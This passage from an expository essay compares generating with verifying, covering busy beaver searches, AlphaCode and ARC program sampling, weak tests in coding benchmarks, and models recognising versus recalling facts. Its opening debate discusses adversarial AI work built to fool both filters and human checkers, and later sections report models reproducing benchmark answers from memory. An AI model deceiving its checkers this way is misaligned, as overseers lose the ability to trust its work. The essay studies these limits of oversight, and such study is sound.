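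Wentworth answered Christiano along similar lines. He argued that checking gets hard when it has to work for all inputs, especially when there is an adversary. An adversary will look for cases that fool both the filter and the person using it, so a bad program may look perfectly clear. Reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. He also thought writing secure software takes less work than confirming that a given program has no security holes.

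Christiano agreed that verifying arbitrary software is harder than writing secure software, but he didn't think people who delegate work to AI need to do it. He thought a meaningful chance of catching fraud would be enough. A security hole may be hard to find, but it is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. Some AI systems could therefore search for flaws in other systems' work, and people could check the flaws they report. He asked for an example of a security hole that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out.

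Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples is at most very weak evidence that none exist, because people would mostly fail to notice them. Christiano said we can look for them in cases where the truth eventually comes out, for example through an attack on the software. He had looked at some results from a contest for deceptive C programs and found the tricks easy to recognise once someone explained them.

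Another commenter pointed out that fixing reported flaws one by one doesn't tell us when there are none left. The search for S(5) was in this position for decades. Anyone could have beaten the 1989 champion by producing a machine that ran longer and halted, and others could have checked the claim by running it. Nobody did so for 30 years, and on that basis Aaronson conjectured in 2020, correctly, that no halting five-state machine runs longer. The same reasoning would have failed for six states, where the record from May 2022 stood for three years before mxdys found machines that run vastly longer. How much we can learn from a fruitless search for flaws depends on how likely the search was to find one, which is often hard to know.

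One commenter objected to Wentworth's use of P and NP. These are classes of problems, and whoever checks answers to a problem can choose what counts as a certificate, so checking is never harder than finding. If some program finds a certificate whenever one exists, we can use the empty text as the certificate instead and have the checker run that program and accept if it succeeds. This takes no longer than finding the answer did. The result doesn't contradict Wentworth's example, because someone writing a halting program can pick an easy one, while someone checking programs has to handle any program they are given.

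The same difference appears in a decidable problem. To produce a number with exactly two prime factors, we can multiply two primes, such as 89 × 97 = 8,633. Someone who receives only 8,633 and tries the primes in order will find a divisor on the 24th try. For Cook's product of two 1000-digit primes, the search is hopeless, but whoever made the number can hand over its factors. Similarly, a programmer who writes a program that halts can usually explain why it does. The five-state machines came from a list and had no author, so the collaboration had to find the explanations itself.

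## Programs sampled from a language model and filtered by tests

A complete list is possible for five-state machines because there are only 16.7 trillion tables. Useful programs are often hundreds of characters long, and no computer could list every text of that length. But the programs that people write have a lot in common, so a language model trained on them can propose new programs that are much more likely to work than random text. Someone can then run each program on a few inputs and keep the ones that give the right outputs.

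### From random characters to a trained model

evanthebouncy, in *writing programs with language models*, works through a small example. The task is to place a rectangle on a grid so that it contains all the squares with grass and none of the squares with mushrooms. A program is a string such as "[1,3,1,4]", whose numbers give the positions of the four sides.

Suppose we need this string. A generator that picks nine characters at random from the 100 printable ones has a one in a billion billion chance of writing it. A second generator always puts in the brackets and commas and picks only the four numbers at random, each from 0 to 5, so its chance is (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296. It still produces strings such as "[5,2,1,0]", in which opposite sides are the wrong way round. Only 225 strings have their sides in the right order, so a third generator that picks evenly among those has a chance of 1 in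 225.

None of these generators uses the grass and mushrooms. To train one that does, evanthebouncy makes each puzzle from its answer by drawing a random rectangle, picking some squares, and recording which of them lie inside it. A computer can produce any number of these puzzle-answer pairs without human help. A simple statistical model trained on them solved more puzzles within 100 guesses than a hand-written program did. The last row of the table assumes, for illustration, that a trained model gives each of the four right numbers a probability of one half.

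| Generator | Chance of writing "[1,3,1,4]" | Bits still to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Nine random characters | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 59.8 |
| Four random numbers in the right format | 1 in 1,296 | 10.3 |
| A random rectangle with its sides in order | 1 in 225 | 7.8 |
| A model trained on the task | 1 in 16 | 4 |

Most of the gain in this example comes from the format, which someone specified by hand. For programs in an ordinary language, the model has to learn both the format and what kind of program suits the task.

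Several programs may solve the same problem. If the model gives them a total probability of q, it needs 1/q samples on average to produce one of them. (This is the t/P rule from Levin's search, with the same running time for every sample.)

### AlphaCode's million samples

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, used this approach on programming contests. Contestants get a problem description with one or two worked examples, and the organisers run each submitted program on hidden tests. In one problem, Backspace, a program reads two strings and decides whether typing the first, but pressing backspace in place of some of its letters, could produce the second. The example has four pairs of strings, with the answers yes, no, no, yes. A program that answered at random would get all four right one time in 16.

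AlphaCode works in four steps:

1. Train a language model on 715 gigabytes of public code, and then on about 13,000 contest problems with people's solutions.
2. For a new problem, generate up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make them more varied, put random topic labels and difficulty ratings in the model's instructions.
3. Run every program on the worked examples and discard those that fail. This removes more than 99% of them.
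4. Group the remaining programs by how they behave on further inputs, and submit at most ten.

On 117 problems newer than all the training data, AlphaCode's best version solved 21.0% with a thousand samples per problem, 26.2% with ten thousand, 31.8% with a hundred thousand and 34.2% with a million, so the last 2.4 points took 900,000 more samples per problem. In ten real contests, each with more than 5,000 participants, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3%. Models that reason at length before answering have since overtaken it with far fewer attempts per problem.

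### What the tests and the grouping achieve

If a model writes 100,000 programs for a problem and 10 are correct, ten random picks will include a correct one about 0.1% of the time. Tests that accept every correct program and reject 99% of the wrong ones would leave the 10 correct programs and about 1,000 wrong ones. About 1% of the remaining programs would then be correct, and ten random picks would include a correct one about 10% of the time. The tests provide 6.6 bits of information and improve the odds a hundredfold, but all ten picks would still be wrong about 90% of the time.

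Clustering gives AlphaCode more information about the programs that survive filtering, without requiring any more known correct outputs. Li and colleagues trained a second model to write new inputs for a problem, ran the surviving programs on these inputs, and put programs with identical outputs in the same cluster. Even an input that breaks the problem's rules can help, because it may still separate programs that work differently.

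They then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. They suggest this works because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to behave alike. How much it helps depends on how the wrong programs are distributed. In the example, the 10 correct programs would form one cluster if the new inputs separate them from the wrong ones.

| How the 1,000 wrong survivors behave | Rank of the correct cluster | Result of ten submissions |
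|---|---|---|
| Each is wrong in its own way | 1st | The first one succeeds |
| 100 programs make each of five common mistakes, and the other 500 are all different | 6th | The sixth one succeeds |
| 50 programs make each of twenty common mistakes | 21st | All ten fail |

In the third case, picking clusters at random would be better, succeeding about 48% of the time. With a smaller version of AlphaCode, clustering made almost no difference at a thousand samples per problem (12.2% solved, compared with 12.4% without it), probably because only a handful of programs passed the filter and could be grouped. At a million samples, it raised the solve rate from 24.2% to 28.4%. Even with clustering, AlphaCode solved far fewer problems than it would have with unlimited submissions, so many of the correct programs it generated were never submitted.

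### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Ryan Greenblatt (2024) applied a similar search to ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to be hard to solve from memory. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares, usually three, before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

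Greenblatt had OpenAI's model GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle. He ran them on the example grids, took the 12 programs that came closest, and showed the model what each had produced. The model then wrote about 3,000 revised versions. From all the programs that got every example right, he submitted the three most common outputs for the new grid. This solved 50% of 100 randomly chosen puzzles from the public test set, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, GPT-4o on its own reached 5%.

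Each doubling of the number of samples added about 3 percentage points. Better instructions and revision were a much cheaper way to improve the score:

- With the final mix of instructions, about 5,000 samples solved 37% of puzzles. Greenblatt estimates that his first version of the instructions would have needed 43,000.
- The 3,000 revisions raised the score from 37% to 50%. Without them, he estimates, even his best instructions would have needed about 100,000 samples.

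Revision probably helps so much because it uses more information from the examples than rejection alone does. A failed program's output shows which squares are wrong, and the model can often use that to correct the program.

In comments on the Redwood Research blog's copy of the post, several readers called the method a fancier kind of brute force. Greenblatt replied that it was very far from that, because sampling from all possible programs would not work nearly as well. The rectangle example supports him, since a random string rarely even has the form of a program. But a search without a language model doesn't have to use random strings. ARC Prize notes that simple enumeration had reached up to 50% on ARC years earlier. Readers also pointed out that an earlier system had scored about as well on the public test set. Greenblatt agreed, and wrote that he would not have claimed the state of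 the art if he had known.

One sceptical reader said he would be more impressed if the model needed fewer than 500 programs. Greenblatt later reported 36% with about 256 samples per puzzle and two submissions instead of three. The reader said this changed his mind only slightly.

ARC Prize credited Greenblatt with 43% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, a score he reached using 2,048 programs per puzzle. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes the evolutionary search that took over first place. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then overtook these program searches.

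### Coverage when the number of samples grows

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues measured how coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, changes with the number of samples. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of AlphaCode's contest problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. Coverage often rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of samples grew tenfold.

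The coverage formula for a single problem gives a different curve. If a fraction p of the model's programs are correct, coverage goes from near zero to near one as the number of samples passes 1/p, and then hardly changes. A steady rise over several orders of magnitude therefore means that the problems differ widely in difficulty, with p ranging from perhaps one in ten to one in ten thousand. More samples won't necessarily solve every problem in practice. The Pythia models, which Brown and colleagues think were trained on less code, solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 tries.

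The best-known result is on SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model receives a report or request, along with the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve it. On a subset called SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of tasks with one attempt per task and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6%, while one attempt per task with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24.0%.

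These figures count a task as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's hidden tests. The project's developers added those tests in the same change that fixed the problem. Someone with a new bug would have to write their own tests to find the good patch among the 250, so the figures overstate the advantage of repeated sampling over a single attempt.

Stronger models have made this much sampling unnecessary. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a best score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, another subset of the tasks.

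### Tests that accept wrong programs

More attempts don't make an accepted program more likely to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues argue that, when tests accept some wrong programs, there is therefore a limit to what a weak model can achieve by trying again.

For example, a weak model might be right 20% of the time on each of a set of similar tasks, with tests that accept every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 programs, 20 correct and 8 wrong ones pass, so an accepted program is correct 71% of the time. A strong model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt does better, even if the weak model has unlimited computing time. If the tests accepted only 1% of the wrong programs, the weak model's accepted programs would be correct 96% of the time, and it would need fewer than five attempts on average to get one accepted.

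Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. Models wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. The researchers filtered the programs with the original tests, then checked the accepted ones with much larger sets of tests written by other researchers. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Several of the weaker models could not have matched GPT-4o's first attempt with any number of samples.

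Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that happen to pass. That may be true, but a weaker model also writes more wrong programs for each correct one, so a larger share of its accepted programs would be wrong even if its mistakes were no harder to detect.

Incorrect programs that passed the tests were also concentrated in tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct. One wrong program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed.

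They also measured the best number of attempts, again treating computing as free. The best number was at most five for all four models they show when an accepted wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good. If bugs do enough harm, it is best not to use the model at all. When the harm was smaller, the best number varied a lot and was much higher for some models. They used tests written by people and didn't revise failed programs, so the results don't apply directly to systems like Greenblatt's.

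### Audits of coding benchmarks

Li and colleagues had found similar problems in the data for AlphaCode. They examined by hand one accepted program for each of 50 problems that a model had apparently solved. With the original contest data, which had 12 tests per problem, 62% of these programs were wrong. (They call this the false-positive rate, but it is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that the tests accept.) They then added tests, bringing the average to 204 per problem, and removed problems that still had too few. After that, 4% of the accepted programs they examined were wrong, and another 42% were too slow to meet the contest's time limits.

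Contest organisers' tests also miss errors. *Codehacks* (2025) describes a study of 541,552 accepted programs for 939 problems from the contest site AtCoder. Additional random tests found errors in accepted programs for 43.1% of the problems.

Tests for real software have to cover more. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) automatically searches for inputs on which patches that passed SWE-bench's tests behave differently from the developers' own patches. It also finds that SWE-bench inflates scores significantly by leaving out test files that the developers didn't change when they fixed the problem.

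A patch can also pass the tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They rejected some for not fixing the problem, some for breaking other code, and some for being badly written or ignoring the project's conventions.

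The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR finds that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. The models could not respond to comments, which human contributors usually can, and METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems.

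OpenAI's audits found many cases of the opposite error, where tests reject correct programs. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing only tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task description didn't, and in another 18.8% they checked for features that it didn't mention. In one task, the tests load a function called get_annotation, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails.

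OpenAI chose these tasks because models had failed them, so the rate for the whole benchmark must be lower. But 59.4% of the 138 tasks is 82, so at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated 5–10%.

Some models pass such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included information about a later version of the software, which had the option the tests required. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. A model trained on the answer has information that the task doesn't provide, so its score overstates how well it would do on a new bug.

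OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in February 2026, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Human reviewers judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken, which leaves 482 sound ones. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, so at least 105 of those passes were on tasks the reviewers considered broken. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone how many of these were incomplete patches that the tests didn't catch, and how many came from good guesses or from memory.

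### What better tests cost

Stroebl and colleagues' ceiling depends on the tests, so better tests will raise it. In the earlier example, 10 of the 100,000 programs are correct. If the tests accepted one wrong program in 10,000 instead of one in 100, only about 10 wrong programs would pass, and ten random picks from the programs that passed would almost certainly include a correct one.

Filtering can still work if the tests reject some correct programs. If they rejected three of the ten correct programs, ten picks from the remaining 17 programs would still almost never fail. Drawing more samples from the model can usually make up for such losses. But if the tests require a function name that nobody mentioned, they may reject every correct program the model is likely to write, and then more samples won't help.

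Adding tests often leads to rejecting more correct programs as well as more wrong ones. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that HardTests, a set of contest tests aimed at unusual inputs, rejects 89% of wrong programs but accepts only 68% of correct ones. *CodeHacker* (2026) reports that the same set rejects 79% of wrong programs and accepts 98% of correct ones. *CodeHacker* first removed test inputs that broke the problems' rules, which may explain much of the difference. By its count, 29% of the test inputs in AlphaCode's dataset were invalid. Brown and colleagues had already noticed that, as a result, the tests for 35 of 122 problems in that dataset rejected programs the dataset lists as correct.

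Even with the invalid inputs removed, *CodeHacker* finds that AlphaCode's tests accept 24% of wrong programs, so passing them gives only about 2 bits of evidence that a program is correct. The worked examples in AlphaCode's contest problems rejected more than 99% of the model's samples, but a model's typical sample is easier to catch than a contestant's wrong program, because contestants usually fix obvious errors before they submit. A false-positive rate measured on one set of wrong programs may therefore be much too low for another.

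Making tests takes computing time and, more importantly, correct answers. Li and colleagues made small random changes to existing inputs and kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They allowed up to ten hours of processor time per problem. If all 13,610 problems had used the full allowance, this would have taken one processor more than 15 years. The method also needs 30 correct programs to begin with, so it can't provide tests for a problem that nobody has solved. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports that tests made by such changes are often poor. It uses AI agents to write better ones and checks them on 1.72 million programs from contestants, which again requires knowing which programs are correct.

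There are ways around this for some tasks. A slow program that is easy to get right can supply the answers for small inputs. To test a sorting program, we only need to check that its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. But for a change to a large piece of software, people usually have to decide what counts as correct, and their time is expensive. To select the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidates. In its later audit, at least six engineers reviewed each audited task, and they found flaws in 82 of the tasks that had passed the first review.

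## Recognising a fact and recalling it: what a trained filter knows

Testing a program requires knowing some of the right outputs. We can't test an answer to "What was the final score?" by running it, and without a reference book the only filter may be a model's memory. Language models sometimes recognise a correct answer that they can't produce. If they did this reliably enough, we could find the answer by listing every possibility and asking the model about each one.

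### Learning invented facts

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how models learn to recall and recognise facts. Nobody knows how often a given fact appeared in a commercial model's training data, so they invented 150 facts in areas such as medicine and politics. One was that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained two models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion, on ten differently worded sentences per fact.

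The training sentences contained no questions. In the tests, the models had to name the cure (generation) or judge a proposed cure (verification). Models tend to answer yes to yes/no questions, so each one came in two versions, one asking whether the proposed cure was correct and the other whether it was incorrect.

All eight models learned to verify facts before they learned to generate them. For a while, a model could recognise most of the facts but produce almost none. The gap usually closed with more training, although it persisted throughout in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

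The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to name the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined slowly and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts.

In a third experiment, they replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models soon gave only the new answer when asked the question, but when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both the new and the old. No training sentence had called the old answer wrong. The two answers don't contradict each other here, because a disease can have two cures, but a filter that accepts outdated answers is a problem for facts that change.

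The control questions paired the invented cure with a real disease, such as malaria, so they show little about whether a model would reject a second invented cure for Blue Striped Axzazari. The model would have to do this if someone listed all the possible cures.

### Prices, scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on real facts from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. For each fact, they asked for the answer, then asked about the right answer and about one wrong answer. The wrong answers were near misses, with index values off by at most 2%, each team's score off by one to ten points, and two of the five lottery numbers off by up to 20.

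The models could neither recall nor recognise facts that had little coverage on the web. With more coverage they could recognise a fact, and with more still they could also recall it. The table gives averages over the three sets of facts at low reasoning effort. The last column is log₂(t/f), the number of bits an acceptance supplies.

| Model | Recalls the answer | Accepts the right answer | Rejects a wrong answer | Bits per acceptance |
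|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 1.2 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 0.6 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 0.8 |

GPT 5.4 Nano accepted a higher percentage of wrong answers than of right ones, so its approval counts slightly against an answer. With more reasoning, GPT 5.4 accepted 90% of right answers instead of 82%, but also 39% of wrong ones instead of 36%, so its approval was almost equally informative at both settings.

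Some verdicts had little to do with memory. In one answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the numbers given for a 2002 lottery draw because it reasoned that statements in such prompts usually match the record.

The models also had trouble with facts that change. When asked which song held a given place in the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week, they were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than the song that held that place a week earlier or later.

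### Two candidates or ten thousand

Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about the score of an NBA game from 2013, and Alice is right. GPT 5.4 recalls about half of the scores from that period. When asked whether a proposed score is right, it accepts 80% of right scores and rejects 88% of wrong ones. If its verdicts on the two proposals are independent, it accepts only Alice's score 70% of the time, only Bob's 2.4% of the time, both 10% of the time, and neither 17.6% of the time. The yes/no questions work better for settling this dispute than asking for the score.

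Now suppose nobody has proposed a score, so we list every possible one. If each team scored between 70 and 169 points, there are 9,900 possible results, excluding ties. At the same error rates, the model accepts about 1,190 wrong scores, and a random pick from those it accepts is right about one time in 1,500. Asking the model for the score directly gives the right answer half the time.

The next table extends the measured rates to longer lists.

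| Wrong candidates per right one | Accepted answers that are right: GPT 5.4, average | Gemini 3.1 Pro, average | GPT 5.4, games from 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 83% | 87% |
| 10 | 19% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 4.6% | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

This extrapolation may be too pessimistic for long lists, because most wrong scores on a full list are further from the true score than the ones in the test. But even if the model rejected every score more than ten points off for either team, about 440 wrong scores would remain, and it would accept 53 of them. A random pick from the accepted scores would be right about 1.5% of the time, still far less often than asking the model directly. The extrapolation may also be too optimistic, because we would only need the list for games whose scores the model can't recall, and it probably recognises those scores less reliably than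 average.

Adding a second model helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same wrong NBA score 17.2% of the time, 2.28 times the rate expected from independent errors. This overlap reduces their combined filtering by about 1.2 bits.

Someone who knows a little about a fact can be good at recognising it and very poor at recalling it. A person who knows only that a friend's birthday is in autumn will accept the right date and reject three-quarters of the wrong ones, which is 88% accuracy on an equal mix of right and wrong dates. If they have to name the date, they will be right one time in 91, because knowing the season gives them two bits of information and naming the date takes 8.5. This may be why the models learned to verify facts before they learned to recall them, if they pick up information about each fact gradually,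 though Davidson and colleagues did not test this explanation.

By the same measure, GPT 5.4 shows more knowledge when it recalls half of the scores than when it judges 84% of yes/no questions correctly. Recalling half of the scores raises the chance of getting the right one from 1 in 9,900 to 1 in 2, a gain of 12.3 bits, while a yes verdict supplies 2.7 bits.

### Turning a filter into a generator and back

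Rejection sampling turns any filter into a generator by drawing candidates from a source until the filter accepts one. If the filter accepts a fraction *a* of the candidates, this takes 1/*a* draws on average. The accepted texts keep the relative frequencies they had in the source. The generator has all the information in the filter, but it can be extremely slow, for example when the filter accepts only fluent English and the source produces random letters.

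We can also turn a generator into a filter, for example by accepting a score only if it matches the one the model gives when asked. For the games from 2013, this filter accepts half of the right scores and about one in 20,000 of the wrong ones, so an acceptance provides 13.3 bits. It does far better on the list of 9,900 than asking the yes/no questions does. When the choice is between Alice and Bob, it does worse in one respect, because it accepts neither about half the time.

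Another way to turn a generator into a filter is to accept any text whose probability under the model is above some threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use this filter in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to prove a minimum error rate for generators.

### Good generators are good classifiers

Kalai and colleagues consider a base model, which has learned only to imitate a body of text, and assume that this text contains no errors. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but wrong ones, with sizes |V| and |E|. The filter accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. We test the filter on an equal mix of valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training distribution, and wrong texts drawn evenly from E. If it misjudges a share c of them, the share of wrong texts in the model's own output is at least

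2c − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes texts that the filter accepts and how often such texts occur in the training distribution. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Each wrong text that the filter accepts has a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore writes accepted wrong texts at least as often as they turn up in an even draw from E.
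2. Suppose the filter rejects a share r of the valid texts. The model then writes rejected texts at least r − δ of the time.
3. Some of those are valid, but the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. So the model writes rejected wrong texts at least r − δ − |V|/|E| of the time.
4. Adding the results of steps 1 and 3 gives the bound, because the share of wrong texts accepted plus the share of valid texts rejected is 2c.

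If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the best the model can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the filter rejects every date, including the right one, and c is one half. By the bound, the model is wrong at least 99.725% of the time. The actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the bound because the model never writes the dates that appear in the training text, so its δ is large. Base models usually have a small δ because the ordinary training objective rewards matching the text. Later training can make δ larger, so Kalai and colleagues don't consider such errors inevitable in a finished product.

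They also show that a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, should be at least about the share of such facts in its training text that appear only once. If 20% of them appear only once, we should expect errors on at least about 20% of such questions. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen.

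### Good classifiers can be hopeless generators

The bound doesn't work in reverse. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, study models trained to score answers. One kind, the implicit reward model, computes its score from the probabilities that a language model gives to an answer y to a question x before and after training:

score = β ln(probability of y after training / probability of y before training),

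where β is a fixed positive number. Suppose that, before training, the model gives correct answers a total probability of one in a trillion. Training then multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1,000 and slightly lowers all the others. Every correct answer now scores higher than every wrong one, so the model can rank answers perfectly. But it will write a correct answer only one time in a billion.

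This is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' bound, because their filter uses the probability itself rather than the change in it. The correct answers here are still far too improbable to pass that filter.

The theorem of Razin and colleagues shows that such a model can exist, but not that training will find it. They therefore trained a model with a billion parameters to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once. Given a correct and an incorrect route on a network it had not seen, the model scored the correct one higher 99.3% of the time. When asked to write a route, it never produced a correct one.

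Even 99.3% is low for a search. A network of ten points has 181,440 possible round trips. If one is correct and each of the others has a 0.7% chance of outscoring it, about 1,270 of them will. (For this problem, a short program can check any route exactly.)

The scores also depend on wording. Razin and colleagues find that implicit reward models often rank paraphrased or translated answers less accurately than the originals. Training that raises the score of one answer can lower the score of another with the same meaning.

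### Learning from correct examples alone

Many wrong statements are never labelled as wrong. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) ask what a learner can achieve from correct examples alone. They treat a language as any infinite set of strings. An adversary picks one language from a possibly infinite list that the learner knows, then reveals its strings one at a time and must eventually reveal every one. The learner can check whether a string belongs to any language on the list, but doesn't know which language the adversary picked.

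A simplified version of one of their examples uses integers instead of strings. The list contains "all integers from a upwards" for every integer a, positive or negative, and also "all integers". The learner can always produce a new member of the language easily, by naming the number one higher than the highest so far.

Identifying the language means settling on the right one after finitely many mistakes, which is impossible here. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "all integers from 0 upwards". The learner must guess this at some point, or it would fail when that is the right language. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "all integers from −1 upwards", and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner never settles on it.

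Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every list of languages, some method eventually produces only valid new strings, whichever language the adversary picks. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes how their method works. After n examples, the method forms a sequence of languages that contain all the examples, each lying inside the one before. It then outputs a new string from the last language in the sequence that is among the first n on the list. From some point on, the adversary's language is in the sequence and the method picks either that language or one inside it, so its output is valid.

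*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out that the definition lets the learner sacrifice breadth by permanently leaving out parts of the language. In the example with numbers, the learner never has to name a negative one.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, add a detector to this game. It sees the correct strings one by one and can check whether a language model would output any given string. It must settle on the right verdict about whether any of the model's outputs are false. They prove that a detector given only correct examples can do this for exactly those lists of languages for which identification is possible.

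In the example, suppose the model can output any integer. It makes errors if the true language is "all integers from a upwards" and none if the language is "all integers". The adversary uses the same trick, showing numbers from 0 upwards until the detector reports errors, then showing −1 as well and waiting for the next report, and so on. The detector reports errors infinitely often, even though the true language turns out to be "all integers".

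(Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a different list, the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, and state that detection is impossible there. This seems to be a slip. The smallest number that ever appears identifies the language, so by their own theorem detection is possible.)

If the detector also receives wrong strings labelled as wrong, it can always succeed eventually by waiting for one that the model would output. But the proof assumes that every possible string eventually arrives with a correct label, which requires infinitely many labelled strings. A detector that hasn't found an error can never be sure that none is coming. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many wrong examples are enough in practice.

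### Why these results are compatible

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator can restrict its output to safe strings, whereas a detector has to classify anything the model might output, including the difficult cases. John Wentworth's argument about halting programs relied on the same difference.

Kalai and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion about generators because their base model has to match the training text as a whole. That text contains many birthdays, so the model generates birthdays too, including some it could not have learned. A generator that could omit those would avoid the errors.

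The training data for the implicit reward model that learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles included wrong routes labelled as wrong, so Karbasi and colleagues' negative result doesn't apply to it. Davidson and colleagues' models were trained only on correct sentences about the invented facts, yet learned to reject some wrong answers. This is possible when a question has a single answer, because learning it rules out all the others. When the answer changed, the models didn't rule out the old one and accepted both.

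### Where a trained filter gets its information

A trained filter gets most of the information it needs to single out an answer from its training data. How much each example supplies depends on what the filter is learning. The statement "her birthday is 9 October" supplies all 8.5 bits needed to pick out the date, while "her birthday is not 3 March" supplies only 0.004 bits. Examples of wrong answers are more informative when there is a pattern to learn, because the rule that excludes one also excludes many others.

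Anyone who trains a filter needs to find out how often it accepts wrong candidates. Suppose it rejects every one of n wrong candidates drawn at random. If its actual false-positive rate is f, the chance of this is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when f is more than about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So a perfect score on n wrong candidates shows, with 95% confidence, only that f is no higher than about 3/n.

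| Wrong examples tested, all rejected | Highest plausible f | Bits this can certify, at most | Wrong answers accepted from 10,000, at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5.1 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 8.4 | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 13.3 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 18.3 | 0.03 |

Every further bit requires twice as many examples. To show that a filter would accept, on average, no more than one wrong answer from a list of N, we need about 3N labelled wrong examples. For a single question, labelling the list itself would be less work, so testing the filter is worthwhile only if people then use it on many similar questions. Testing a filter for the trillion versions of a passage about the village whose records burned would require over three trillion examples.

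The limit also assumes that the test examples resemble the wrong candidates the filter will check later, and that nobody chose the filter because it did well on those examples. If someone tries 1,000 filters on the same examples and keeps one with a perfect score, the limit rises from 3/n to about 10/n. A filter with a mathematical proof that it never errs, like the busy beaver deciders, doesn't need a test sample.

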